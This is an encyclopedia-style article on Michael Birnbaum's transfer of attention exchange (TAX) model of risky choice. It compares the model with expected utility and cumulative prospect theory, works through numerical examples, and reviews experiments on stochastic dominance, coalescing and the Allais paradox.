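# Birnbaum's transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model of risky choice

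## Gambles, expected utility and prospect theory

The transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model is a mathematical theory of how people choose between gambles whose prizes and probabilities they know. Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, developed it from his earlier work on how people combine pieces of information into one judgment. In the model, each prize has a weight that depends on its probability and its rank among the gamble's prizes. Usually some weight shifts from the better prizes to the worse ones.

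The dispute over TAX is largely about its main competitor, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. CPT implies that people follow certain principles of choice, whatever their individual tastes. In *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles*, Birnbaum (2004) reported four paradoxes that contradict CPT, from studies with 3,440 participants. Kellen (2020) noted that prospect theory has kept its standing despite a growing body of such results. Testing continues, and Birnbaum's *Brief Vita* lists a 2025 paper with Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart, subtitled "a quasi-adversarial collaboration", on one of the disputed principles.

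### Branches and expected utility

In this literature, a gamble is a list of prizes with their probabilities. For example, ($96, 0.90; $12, 0.10) is a 90 percent chance of $96 and a 10 percent chance of $12. Each prize and its probability form a branch, and the branch probabilities add up to 1. Branches depend on how the gamble is displayed to the person choosing, so ($96, 0.85; $96, 0.05; $12, 0.10) has three branches even though it offers the same chances as the first gamble. Much of the argument about TAX concerns whether this difference affects people's choices.

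The expected value of a gamble is the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. For a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing it is $50, yet most people would rather have $45 for sure. Preferring a sure amount to a gamble of equal or higher expected value is risk aversion. Daniel Bernoulli explained it in 1738 by supposing that people care about the utility of money, its subjective value, and that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Expected utility (EU) theory puts utilities in place of dollars and leaves the probabilities alone:

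EU(G) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of prize xᵢ, and u is the person's utility function. Birnbaum (2018), in *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk*, gives the example of a pauper who owns $50 and whose utility is the square root of wealth. Taking the sure $45 gives √95, or about 9.75. The coin toss gives 0.5 × √150 + 0.5 × √50, or about 9.66, so the pauper takes the $45. Someone with the same utility function and $1,000 would buy the coin toss from the pauper for $45, because the square root curve is nearly straight over such a small change in a larger fortune. In EU, the bend in u is the only source of risk aversion.

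In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory from four axioms, which many economists came to regard as the definition of rational choice under risk. The axiom that caused problems was independence, under which a person who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble.

### The Allais paradox

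Maurice Allais, a French economist, published two pairs of gambles in 1953 that set this axiom against most people's inclinations. In Birnbaum's version the first choice is between

A = ($1 million, 0.11; $0, 0.89) and B = ($2 million, 0.10; $0, 0.90),

and the second is between

C = $1 million for sure and D = ($2 million, 0.10; $1 million, 0.89; $0, 0.01).

Many people choose B and C. Writing M for a million and cancelling what the two sides share, EU turns those choices into two inequalities:

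C over D: 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($2M) + 0.01u($0)
B over A: 0.11u($1M) < 0.10u($2M) + 0.01u($0)

No utility function satisfies both. This is called the "common consequence paradox" because the pairs differ in the consequence their options share: A and B share a 0.89 chance of nothing (part of the 0.90 branch in B), and C and D share a 0.89 chance of $1 million. According to EU, whatever two options share should not affect the choice between them.

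Professionals make the same pair of choices. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a version in which the prizes depended on the change in the Dow Jones index by the next day's close. Offered $25,000 for certain, 68 percent chose it over a bet that paid $75,000 if the change exceeded 35 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $25,000 if it was below 30. When both options instead paid nothing for a change below 30, with the other prizes unchanged, 77 percent chose the bet with the $75,000 prize. Fifty-three percent of the managers chose the certain $25,000 in the first problem and the $75,000 bet in the second, a pattern that contradicts EU.

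### Original prospect theory and its editing rules

One way out is to let people distort probabilities as well as money. Ward Edwards, Tversky's teacher, did this in 1954, and Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory on the same idea in 1979:

PV(G) = Σ w(pᵢ) u(xᵢ)

The function w converts each probability separately into a decision weight. Small probabilities get weights larger than the probabilities themselves, and large ones get smaller weights. Utility now applies to gains and losses from the person's current position rather than to total wealth.

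The Allais choices are no longer contradictory. If u($0) = 0, choosing B requires w(0.10)u($2M) > w(0.11)u($1M), and choosing C requires [1 − w(0.89)]u($1M) > w(0.10)u($2M). Both can hold if w(0.11) + w(0.89) < 1.

But weights that need not add up to 1 cause a new difficulty. Consider

($100, 0.01; $99, 0.01; $98, 0.98) and ($102, 0.50; $101, 0.50).

Every prize in the second gamble is larger than every prize in the first. Suppose, for illustration, that w(0.01) = 0.05, w(0.50) = 0.42 and w(0.98) = 0.88, with utility equal to dollars. The first gamble then has a value of about 96 and the second about 85. The weights add up to 0.98 in the first gamble but only 0.84 in the second, and this difference outweighs the second gamble's larger prizes.

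Kahneman and Tversky thought it unlikely that anyone would choose so badly, and they added restrictions and editing rules to the formula. (For a gamble with exactly two prizes, both gains, their theory already used weights that depended on rank.) Under the editing rules, before any weighing, people discard an option when they can plainly see that another dominates it, merge branches that have the same prize (combination), and strike out branches that both gambles share (cancellation). Birnbaum points out that someone who always combines and cancels will behave as EU requires in the Allais problems, so the theory then fails to predict the paradox that motivated it. The theory is also hard to refute, because its predictions depend on which editing rules a person applies.

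### Cumulative prospect theory

John Quiggin and others found a formula in the 1980s that needed no such rules for dominance. They transformed the chance of doing at least this well instead of the chance of each separate prize. Tversky and Kahneman adopted the idea for CPT, with separate weighting functions for gains and losses. For a gamble with no losses the value is

CPV(G) = Σ [W(Pᵢ) − W(Qᵢ)] u(xᵢ)

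where Pᵢ is the chance of winning xᵢ or more, Qᵢ is the chance of winning strictly more than xᵢ, and W rises steadily from W(0) = 0 to W(1) = 1. In ($96, 0.90; $12, 0.10) the weight of the $96 is W(0.90) and the weight of the $12 is 1 − W(0.90). For gains the weights always add up to 1.

Tversky and Kahneman gave W an inverse-S shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, so the best and worst prizes get extra weight and those in the middle get less. This is CPT's form of rank dependence. It accounts for the Allais choices if 1 − W(0.99) is larger than W(0.11) − W(0.10), meaning that raising the probability of winning from 0.99 to 1 adds more weight than raising it from 0.10 to 0.11.

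### Three principles that separate the theories

**Stochastic dominance.** One gamble dominates another if its chance of paying at least any given amount is never lower and is sometimes higher.

($100, 0.50; $10, 0.50) dominates
($100, 0.40; $10, 0.60).

CPT can never rank a dominated gamble first, and a rearrangement of its formula shows why. List the prizes from best, x₁, to worst, xₙ, and collect the terms in W:

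CPV(G) = u(xₙ) + Σ W(Pᵢ) [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₊₁)], with i running from 1 to n − 1

The person is sure to win at least the worst prize, so the CPT value of a gamble starts with that prize's utility. Each better prize adds its gain in utility over the next lower prize, multiplied by W of the probability of winning at least that better prize. Two gambles can be compared over a single list of prizes, with probability zero for any prize that a gamble lacks. For every prize on the list, the dominating gamble has at least as high a probability of winning that prize or better, and for at least one prize the probability is higher. Its total must therefore be larger, because W and u are both increasing. The proof requires no other property of either function, so no choice of parameters can make CPT predict a violation of dominance.

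**Coalescing.** Merging branches that have the same prize, by adding their probabilities, leaves the value of a gamble unchanged.

($96, 0.85; $96, 0.05; $12, 0.10) has the same value as
($96, 0.90; $12, 0.10).

In CPT, the two $96 branches, taken one after the other, have weights W(0.85) and W(0.90) − W(0.85). These add up to W(0.90), the weight of the merged branch, and the intermediate term cancels in the same way wherever a branch is split. In the 1979 formula, the two branches have a total weight of w(0.85) + w(0.05), which in general differs from the merged branch's weight, w(0.90).

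**Restricted branch independence.** If two gambles share a branch, changing the prize on that branch to another common prize should not reverse the preference, so long as the number of branches and their probabilities stay fixed. Anyone who prefers

A person who prefers ($44, 0.10; $40, 0.10; $2, 0.80) to ($98, 0.10; $10, 0.10; $2, 0.80) should also prefer ($110, 0.80; $44, 0.10; $40, 0.10) to ($110, 0.80; $98, 0.10; $10, 0.10).

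CPT allows violations here because raising the common prize from $2 to $110 moves it from worst to best, which shifts the other branches along the W curve. With an inverse-S curve, CPT also restricts the direction of the violations. The $98 gets extra weight when it is the best prize, which favours the riskier gamble in the first pair, and the $10 gets extra weight when it is the worst, which favours the safer gamble in the second. Anyone who switches should therefore switch from the riskier gamble to the safer one.

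| Theory | Stochastic dominance | Coalescing | Restricted branch independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Must hold | Must hold | Must hold |
| Original prospect theory, without editing | Can fail | Can fail | Must hold |
| CPT | Must hold | Must hold | Can fail |
| TAX | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

A person cannot make the Allais choices if their preferences are transitive (they prefer A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C) and satisfy both coalescing and restricted branch independence. Each theory that explains the paradox therefore drops at least one of these last two principles. The theories differ in which they drop, and Birnbaum's experiments use this difference. People in these experiments violate all three principles in the table.

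Tversky and Kahneman considered it an advantage that CPT satisfies dominance without an editing rule, but they conceded that the new formula could no longer explain violations in cases where the dominance is hard to see, some of which they had reported in 1986. They also kept a framing phase, in which a person forms a representation of the options before valuing them, and acknowledged that no formal theory of framing existed. The proofs above apply to gambles as the person has framed them, so a defender of CPT could argue that a violation arose from the framing.

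### Configural weighting before prospect theory

TAX belongs to a family of models that is older than both versions of prospect theory and began outside the study of gambles. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked people to rate the overall morality of pairs of objectionable acts. The ratings depended on how far apart the two acts were in morality as well as on their average, which a simple averaging rule does not allow.

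*The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* (Birnbaum, 1974) reported a fuller test. In it, 300 undergraduates imagined people described by two adjectives and rated, on a nine-point scale, how much they would like them. One bad trait was enough to produce an unfavourable impression, and the other trait then made less difference. If the students had simply averaged, changing one adjective would have shifted the rating by the same amount whatever the other adjective was.

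The rating scale itself might explain this result, since a point near the bottom might stand for a bigger difference in liking than a point near the top. So Birnbaum asked another 195 students to compare two imaginary people, on a scale where 5 meant liking them equally and 9 meant a very strong preference for the second. When the first person was "understanding" and "malicious" and the second was "understanding" and "loyal", the mean rating was 7.58. When both were "obnoxious" instead of "understanding", it was 6.37. Under an additive rule the two ratings would be equal, however unevenly people use the numbers. Of the 195 students, 170 leaned towards the predicted pattern and 12 against it.

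Birnbaum's explanation was configural weighting: the weight of an item depends on its rank among the items that appear with it. For two items with values s₁ > s₂ the impression is

(0.5 + ω)s₁ + (0.5 − ω)s₂

A negative ω shifts weight to the less favourable item. At ω = 0 the rule is an ordinary average, and at ω = −0.5 only the worse item counts. The 1974 data did not rule out a rival model, which could also produce the pattern by giving each adjective its own fixed weight, with larger weights for bad adjectives. Configural weighting needed fewer parameters and fitted slightly better.

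Stronger support for weighting by rank came from judgments of used-car prices. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, gave people estimates of a car's value from different sources and asked some for the highest price a buyer should pay and others for the lowest a seller should accept. Those judging for the buyer gave more weight to the lower estimate, while those judging for the seller gave more to the higher. A fixed weight for each estimate would not easily explain this difference. More recently, Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, found that a configural model described people's intentions to take a new COVID-19 vaccine better than additive or constant-weight averaging models did.

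When applied to a gamble, the same rule gives the lower prize more weight than its probability. A person can therefore choose $45 over a 50–50 chance of $100 or nothing, even if each additional dollar is worth the same to them.

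## How the TAX model values a gamble

TAX extends the two-item rule above to gambles with any number of branches and unequal probabilities. The value of a gamble is a weighted average of the utilities of its prizes, and four steps produce it:

1. Replace each branch's probability p with t(p), a function that rises more and more slowly as p increases.
2. Rank the n branches from the best prize to the worst.
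3. For every pair of branches, move a share δ/(n + 1) of the better branch's t(p) to the worse branch.
4. Multiply the utility of each prize by its branch's new weight, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the weights.

The transfers leave the sum of the weights unchanged, since one branch gains whatever another loses. For a gamble with two branches, with probabilities p and 1 − p for the better and worse prize, the weights are

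a = t(p) − δt(p)/3
b = t(1 − p) + δt(p)/3

For three branches with probabilities p, q and r, from best to worst, they are

A = t(p) − 2δt(p)/4
B = t(q) + δt(p)/4 − δt(q)/4
C = t(r) + δt(p)/4 + δt(q)/4

The best branch gives weight to both of the others. The middle branch receives some from the best and gives some to the worst, which only receives. If δ is negative, weight moves upwards instead, and each transfer is a share of the worse branch's t(p). (Birnbaum's early papers give δ the opposite sign.)

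Birnbaum predicts the choices of new groups using t(p) = p^0.7, u(x) = x and δ = 1, which he calls the prior parameters. He based them roughly on earlier data and has used them for some 20 years, mainly to predict how students choose between gambles with small prizes. The straight-line utility function is a simplification. In *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008) cite two earlier studies that fitted u(x) = x^β to individuals and found median exponents of 0.61 and 0.41, which imply a clearly bent curve.

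### Risk aversion without curved utility

In a 50–50 gamble both branches start with the same weight, t(0.5). With δ = 1, the better branch gives a third of its weight to the worse one, so the final weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, whatever the function t. A 50–50 chance of $100 or nothing is then worth

(1/3) × $100 + (2/3) × $0 = $33.33

A person with these parameters would choose the gamble over a sure $20 but not over a sure $45. Curved utility can add to this risk aversion.

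The same parameters reproduce the Allais choices. In millions of dollars, A is worth about 0.125 and B about 0.236, so the model favours B. The sure million, C, is worth 1 and D about 0.81, so the model favours C even though D's expected value is 1.09. Weber (2007), in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, attributes this mainly to the transfer of weight. D's small chance of nothing takes weight from both of its better branches, while a sure amount loses none because it has only one branch.

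Because the value is an average, it always lies between the utilities of the worst and best prizes. TAX therefore avoids the error that the 1979 formula produced in the example above. It values ($100, 0.01; $99, 0.01; $98, 0.98) at no more than $100 and ($102, 0.50; $101, 0.50) at no less than $101.

### Branch splitting and a dominated gamble

Dominance works differently when the prizes of the two gambles overlap. In *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, Birnbaum (2004) starts with the gamble ($96, 0.90; $12, 0.10) and builds two gambles from it, one slightly better and one slightly worse.

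With the prior parameters, t(0.90) = 0.9289 and t(0.10) = 0.1995. The $96 branch gives up a third of 0.9289, or 0.3096. Its weight falls to 0.6193, and the $12 branch's weight rises to 0.5092. The value is

(0.6193 × 96 + 0.5092 × 12) / 1.1284 = 58.10

The $12 branch has a probability of only 0.10 but ends up with 45 percent of the weight.

Splitting the upper branch to give ($96, 0.85; $96, 0.05; $12, 0.10) leaves the chance of winning each amount unchanged but raises the gamble's value to 64.65. Splitting the lower branch instead, to give ($96, 0.90; $12, 0.05; $12, 0.05), lowers the value to 45.22.

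Raising one of the two $12 prizes to $14 gives the better gamble. This adds $2 times that branch's share of the weight, 0.276, so the value rises from 45.22 to 45.77. In the version with the split upper branch, lowering the $96 prize on the 0.05 branch to $90 gives the worse gamble. This subtracts $6 times 0.259, so the value falls from 64.65 to 63.10. These prize changes are far too small to offset the effects of splitting, so the dominated gamble has the higher value by more than $17, and most undergraduates also choose it.

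| Gamble | Share of weight on $96 and $90 | TAX value |
|---|---|---|
| ($96, 0.90; $12, 0.10) | 0.549 | 58.10 |
| ($96, 0.85; $96, 0.05; $12, 0.10) | 0.627 | 64.65 |
| ($96, 0.90; $12, 0.05; $12, 0.05) | 0.395 | 45.22 |
| Dominating: ($96, 0.90; $14, 0.05; $12, 0.05) | 0.395 | 45.77 |
| Dominated: ($96, 0.85; $90, 0.05; $12, 0.10) | 0.627 | 63.10 |
| Dominating, split: ($96, 0.85; $96, 0.05; $14, 0.05; $12, 0.05) | 0.483 | 53.06 |
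| Dominated, split: ($96, 0.85; $90, 0.05; $12, 0.05; $12, 0.05) | 0.483 | 51.38 |

In the last two rows, a second round of splitting gives both gambles four branches with the same probabilities: 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Each rank then has the same weight in both gambles, and only the prizes differ. Since no prize in the dominating gamble is lower than its counterpart, that gamble must have the higher TAX value. The second round of splitting does not change the CPT values. With parameters estimated from earlier data, these are 42.2 for the dominating gamble and 41.9 for the dominated one in both displays.

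Birnbaum attributes the effect of splitting to the shape of t. The curve flattens as p grows, so two smaller branches have a larger total t than one branch with their combined probability: t(0.85) + t(0.05) is 1.015, while t(0.90) is 0.929. But the transfer of weight between branches matters more in this example. In the two-branch gamble, a third of the $96 branch's weight moves to the $12 branch. When the upper branch is split in two, each part loses only a quarter of its weight to the $12 branch, and the weight that moves from the first part to the second stays on $96. When the lower branch is split instead, the $96 branch loses a quarter of its weight to each part, or half in total.

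Removing one part of the formula at a time separates the two causes. If t(p) = p, only the transfer has an effect, and the dominated gamble is worth 67.20 and the dominating one 50.33. If δ = 0, only the curve of t has an effect, and the values are 81.60 and 78.64. Either part alone reverses the order, but the transfer accounts for most of the gap.

Birnbaum, Yeary and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical evaluation of four models of buying and selling prices of gambles*, note that TAX predicts such reversals in only a very small region of the possible choices between three-branch gambles. An experimenter who drew gambles at random would rarely find one.

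The model also allows some violations that look less plausible. Birnbaum had written that moving probability from a worse branch to a better one always raises a gamble's value in TAX, but he withdrew the claim in an *Erratum* because a model that violates coalescing can also break this rule. With the prior parameters, the gamble ($96, 0.85; $95, 0.05; $12, 0.10) has a value of 64.39. Moving 0.40 of the probability from $96 to $95 makes the gamble worse but raises its value to 65.22. The two upper branches are now equally probable, which increases their combined t(p) and so reduces the share of weight on the $12.

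### Buying and selling prices

The transfer can also depend on a person's role, such as buyer or seller, while the utility function stays the same. In Birnbaum and Stegner's used-car study, ω, the weight shifted to the higher of two items, was about −0.19 for people judging for the buyer and 0.06 for those judging for the seller. In a 50–50 gamble ω equals −δ/6, so these estimates correspond to a δ of about 1.1 for buyers and −0.4 for sellers.

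Economists call the gap between the two prices the endowment effect, and they usually explain it by loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. On this view, sellers ask for more because they count giving up the object as a loss. Tversky and Kahneman proposed a version of this explanation for goods in 1991. Extended to gambles, their version implies that buyers and sellers rank gambles in the same order.

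People can rank the same two gambles differently as buyers and as sellers. Birnbaum and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Birnbaum and Sutton with two 50–50 gambles, one on $96 or nothing and the other on $48 or $36. Most people put a higher price on the first gamble as sellers, but most of the same people put a higher price on the second as buyers. The weights from the used-car study, with linear utility, produce this reversal. The calculated prices for the first and second gambles are $53.76 and $42.72 for sellers, and $29.76 and $39.72 for buyers.

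A later theory, third-generation prospect theory, allows such reversals. It treats a purchase as a gamble in which the buyer gains or loses the difference between the prize and the price. It predicts that the buying and selling prices of a 50–50 gamble add up to the sum of the two prizes. In Birnbaum and Sutton's data, the median buying and selling prices for a gamble on $60 or $48 were $50 and $54, which add up to $104, close to the predicted $108. For a gamble on $96 or $12, the predicted total is also $108, but the median prices were $25 and $50, which add up to only $75. The used-car weights give totals of about $106 and $97, so they also predict that the total falls as the prizes move apart, but by much less.

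In their own experiment, Birnbaum and colleagues found that two configural weight models fitted buying and selling prices better than third-generation prospect theory did, with no more parameters. Of the 66 participants, 51 also violated stochastic dominance by giving higher average prices to the dominated gambles in specially constructed pairs. Because participants priced each gamble separately, side-by-side comparison cannot fully explain the violations.

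### Losses and mixed gambles

Many people refuse a 50–50 bet to win or lose $100. In CPT this is usually the work of a loss-aversion parameter, λ, which multiplies the utility of every loss. TAX needs no such parameter. With the prior parameters the bet is worth

(1/3) × $100 + (2/3) × (−$100) = −$33.33

so the person prefers to keep what they have. The same transfer makes a 50–50 gamble on $100 or $20 worth only $46.67, and the person would rather have $60 for sure. With linear utility and δ = 1, a 50–50 gamble is always worth less than its expected value by one-sixth of the distance between its prizes, whether or not one of them is a loss. Birnbaum and colleagues point out that "loss aversion" can mean either the refusal of such bets or the theory that steeper utility for losses causes it. The refusal alone does not establish the theory.

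For gambles with only losses, Birnbaum and his co-author Jeffrey Bahra added the assumption that outcomes are ranked from worst to best, so weight moves from larger losses to smaller ones. A 50–50 chance of losing $100 or nothing is then worth −$33.33, so a person would prefer it to a sure loss of $50. This fits the common finding that people who avoid risk with gains often seek it with losses. Gambles that mix gains and losses keep the ranking used for gains.

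Because TAX ranks gains and losses together in a mixed gamble, it can violate a principle called gain–loss separability. In CPT the value of a mixed gamble is the value of its gain part plus the value of its loss part, with $0 standing in for the missing outcomes. If G has both the better gain part and the better loss part, G must be better as a whole. Wu and Markle found the opposite pattern in *An Empirical Test of Gain-Loss Separability in Prospect Theory* (2008). In one of their problems every outcome has a probability of 0.25:

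F = win $2,000, win $800, lose $800 or lose $1,000
G = win $1,600, win $1,200, lose $200 or lose $1,600

| | TAX value of F | TAX value of G | Majority preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain part | 497 | 552 | G |
| Loss part | −359 | −276 | G |
| Whole gamble | −280 | −300 | F |

With four equally likely branches, the TAX weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from best to worst. G's loss of $1,600 therefore has much more weight in the whole gamble than in the loss part alone, where weight shifts away from the largest loss.

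Birnbaum and Bahra (2007), in *Gain-Loss Separability and Coalescing in Risky Decision Making*, designed new problems to test separability and coalescing together. One pair was

F = ($100, 0.25; $0, 0.25; −$50, 0.25; −$50, 0.25)
G = ($50, 0.25; $50, 0.25; $0, 0.25; −$100, 0.25).

Under TAX, G has a better gain part and a better loss part than F, but the whole gambles have the same value, −25. Merging the two −$50 branches of F raises its value to −15.5, and merging the two $50 branches of G lowers its value to −34.5.

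People violated both principles systematically. An analysis that allowed the rate of random error to differ between choice problems confirmed the violations of separability in individual data. Although Birnbaum and Bahra estimated no parameters from the new choices, TAX predicted the majority choices fairly well, including where people would violate separability, satisfy it or be indifferent.

Because the model ranks branches differently in all-loss and mixed gambles, improving a gamble can lower its computed value. Kellen, Steiner and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Modeling choice paradoxes under risk*, using a gamble with a 0.85 chance of losing $96 and chances of 0.05 each of losing $14, $12 and $5. They change the $5 loss to $0 and treat the result as a mixed gamble. Their printed values, −75.90 before the change and −32.80 after it, show a rise and appear to be in the wrong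 order. Recomputing with the prior parameters gives −34.24 before the change and −76.13 after it. The share of weight on the $96 loss rises from 0.28 to 0.77, because that branch loses weight to other branches under the first ranking and gains weight from them under the second.

This example depends on counting a gamble with losses and $0 as mixed. Birnbaum and Bahra rank such gambles as all-loss, which gives −32.85 after the change, a slight improvement. But if the $5 loss becomes a gain of one cent, the gamble is mixed on any definition and its value is again about −76, so the objection still holds. Birnbaum and Bahra's own problems contain a milder case, which Kellen and colleagues also mention. A gamble with a 0.5 chance of $0 and two 0.25 chances of losing $50 is worth −20.7. Replacing half of the chance of $0 with a chance of winning $100 lowers the value to −25. Kellen and colleagues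 suggest letting the parameters differ between all-gain, all-loss and mixed gambles, which could avoid the problem but would make the model more complex.

### What "attention" means in the model

TAX's equations contain only weights, although its name suggests a mental process in which lower prizes draw limited attention away from higher ones. If two people have the same weights, TAX predicts the same choices for both, even if one stares at the worst prize and the other hardly looks at it. Choices can therefore support the weights without showing that attention produced them. In *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, Fiedler and Glöckner (2012) make the similar point that both TAX and CPT predict choices but largely leave the processes behind them unspecified.

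Fiedler and Glöckner tracked the eyes of 21 people in one study and 36 in another as they made 50 choices between two-outcome gambles for real money. People looked more often at outcomes with higher probabilities and at those with larger amounts. If looks measured the attention in TAX, one might expect low prizes to attract extra looks, but the studies found no sign of this. They did not test the idea directly, because the analysis related looks to the size of each prize and not to whether it was the better or worse one in its gamble. In the last third of the decision, people also looked increasingly at the gamble they were about to choose, so some looks may follow from a preference instead of helping to form it.

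Other research does connect attention with the weights that choices imply. *Toward an attentional turn in research on risky choice* (Zilker and Pachur, 2022) reviews a study that measured how long people inspected each piece of information on a screen. Those who spent less time on the probabilities had more strongly curved CPT weighting functions. Zilker and Pachur also simulated choices in which attention favoured one gamble over the other but all prizes and probabilities counted at face value. Fitting CPT to these choices still produced distorted weighting functions. Weights estimated with TAX might likewise reflect attention to whole gambles, which differs from a transfer of attention between the branches of one gamble.

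## Experiments on stochastic dominance, branch splitting and the Allais paradox

### A recipe for hidden dominance

The dominance example above comes from a general recipe that Birnbaum published in 1997, before anyone had tested it. Splitting a gamble's lower branch and improving one piece makes a better gamble, and splitting the original's upper branch and worsening one piece makes a worse one. A person who prefers the worse gamble to the better one must break at least one of three rules that CPT requires: transitivity, coalescing, and the rule that raising a prize improves a gamble.

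Birnbaum and Navarrete tried the recipe in 1998 with 100 undergraduates and four pairs of gambles, including

($96, 0.90; $14, 0.05; $12, 0.05) and ($96, 0.85; $90, 0.05; $12, 0.10).

The students chose the dominated gamble about 70 percent of the time. Forty-one of them chose it in all four pairs, and nine never did. A second experiment used 110 new participants and five new pairs, and in each pair a majority again chose the dominated gamble.

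Earlier experiments had also found violations, but never a clear majority. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 example, 58 percent of 124 people chose the dominated gamble, which is not reliably different from half. Confused people choosing at random could explain that result, but not a violation rate of 70 percent.

### Changing the display

In the four 2004 studies, Birnbaum tested whether people would see the dominance if the probabilities were easier to read. The studies had 12 conditions with different ways of displaying the gambles. Participants made 20 choices in a web browser, and three people in each study played one of their chosen gambles for real, with prizes of up to $110. Everyone saw the dominance problems in a merged form, where each gamble had three branches, as in the pair above. They also saw them in a matched form, where further splitting gave each gamble four branches, with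 the same probabilities in both gambles.

| How the display showed probability | Chose dominated gamble, merged form | Chose dominated gamble, matched form |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals | 63% | 13% |
| Pie charts | 66% | 12% |
| Number of tickets for each prize | 71% | 6% |
| List of 20 equally likely prizes | 61% | 9% |
| The same list, at most 10 prizes to a line | 56% | 13% |
| Chance of winning each prize or more | 80% | 18% |

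These figures are for the $96 pair. Across both dominance problems and all 12 conditions, violations averaged 64.3 percent in the merged form and 12.2 percent in the matched form. CPT predicts no difference between the two forms.

The last display in the table produced the most violations of dominance, averaging 83 percent over the two problems, compared with 62 percent in a control group. Yet it should have helped most, because it directly showed the probabilities that a person must compare to spot dominance.

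The list with at most 10 prizes to a line produced the fewest violations, averaging 53 percent. Birnbaum suggests that people treated each line as a branch, in which case TAX predicts a smaller advantage for the dominated gamble. The paper puts that advantage at $4.50, but the formula gives about $14.50, compared with $17.30 in the ordinary merged form. The model therefore predicts a drop in violations, but probably a small one.

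One of the four studies also tested Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of their 1986 result. They had described each gamble as a draw from an urn of coloured marbles and argued that the colours hid the dominance because people compared the prizes for, say, green marbles without noticing that the two urns held different numbers of them. But their two versions of the problem differed in branch splitting as well as colour. Birnbaum varied the two separately. In the merged form, 74.6 percent of choices violated dominance when the two urns had the same colours and 74.1 percent when they did not. In the matched form, the figures were 14.6 and 16.6 percent.

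The same studies also tested two consequences of CPT, upper and lower cumulative independence. Upper cumulative independence implies, for example, that anyone who prefers ($110, 0.80; $98, 0.10; $10, 0.10) to ($110, 0.80; $44, 0.10; $40, 0.10) also prefers ($98, 0.90; $10, 0.10) to ($98, 0.80; $40, 0.20). In 47 of 48 tests, choices shifted in the direction that CPT rules out.

Kathleen Johnson and Jay-Lee Longbottom expected better graphics to remove the violations of stochastic dominance and designed two new displays, which they and Birnbaum tested. One used bar charts. The other stacked the 20 equally likely tickets in columns, so that people could cross out the tickets both gambles shared and compare the rest. In the $96 pair, 70 percent of people chose the dominated gamble with plain text, 72 percent with bar charts and 81 percent with columns. In the matched form, the rates were 21,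 16 and 12 percent, respectively.

### Random error

People often give different answers when they are given the same choice twice. Some apparent violations of a theory must therefore be errors, and the theory could describe people's preferences correctly even if their answers sometimes violate it. Birnbaum accounts for this with "true and error" models, which use repeated choices to estimate how often people make errors.

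Suppose that a proportion a of people truly prefer the dominating gamble and the rest truly prefer the dominated one. On each of two similar problems, everyone has the same probability e of reporting the wrong preference. Then

P(two violations) = ae² + (1 − a)(1 − e)²
P(exactly one violation) = 2e(1 − e)

The second expression does not contain a, so we can estimate the error rate from the number of people with mixed answers, whatever their preferences. In the condition that displayed the chance of winning each prize or a larger one, 441 people answered both problems. Of these, 314 violated dominance twice, 93 once and 34 never. The estimated error rate is 12 percent, and an estimated 92 percent of people truly preferred the dominated gamble. In the control group, which made more errors, that share is an estimated 72 percent. Correcting for error therefore strengthens the evidence against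 CPT.

The error model does not fit perfectly. It predicts that equal numbers of people will err on the first problem and on the second, but the 93 mixed answers split 59 to 34. The method also removes only random error. It counts someone who misreads a display the same way every time as truly preferring the worse gamble, so CPT's defenders can still attribute such choices to framing.

### Special gambles and inexperienced people

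The recipe produces unusual gambles. Birnbaum found that TAX predicted a violation in fewer than 2 out of 10,000 random pairs of three-branch gambles. The psychologists Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, defending a different model, also argued that special features of the test problems, such as a dominant option or a shared branch, might prompt people to use rules they would not use elsewhere. The same argument could be used to defend CPT.

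Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, therefore designed choices without those features. One test used these two:

S = ($66, 0.80; $8, 0.10; $7, 0.10) or R = ($92, 0.60; $90, 0.10; $7, 0.30)
S′ = ($66, 0.70; $63, 0.10; $7, 0.20) or R′ = ($92, 0.70; $8, 0.20; $7, 0.10)

R′ dominates R and S dominates S′, although neither choice contains a dominated option. Under CPT, anyone who prefers R to S must therefore prefer R′ to S′. TAX predicts a switch from R to S′, because the first choice splits the upper branch of R and the lower branch of S, while the second does the opposite.

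After correction for error, an estimated 62 percent of the 167 students had the pattern that CPT rules out. The pattern also appeared in three similar tests, in some cases among fewer people. Birnbaum added a pair of control choices in which larger differences between prizes should outweigh the effect of splitting, and people chose as both TAX and CPT predicted. The results do not support TAX alone, because Jonathan Leland correctly predicted the main pattern before seeing the data, using a model in which people ignore differences that seem small. The control choices were harder to explain with that model.

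The violations may also come from students' inexperience, since violations seem to be less common among educated people. Birnbaum compared 124 undergraduates in a laboratory with 1,224 people recruited online by methods meant to reach the highly educated. The undergraduates chose the dominated gamble 73 and 64 percent of the time on the two problems, and the online group 58 and 46 percent. The groups differed in other ways, so education may not fully explain the difference. Financial incentives seem to matter less. In a 2003 study by Birnbaum and Martin, violation rates were about the same whether students had no financial incentive or a 1 in 15 chance of playing a gamble for up to $220.

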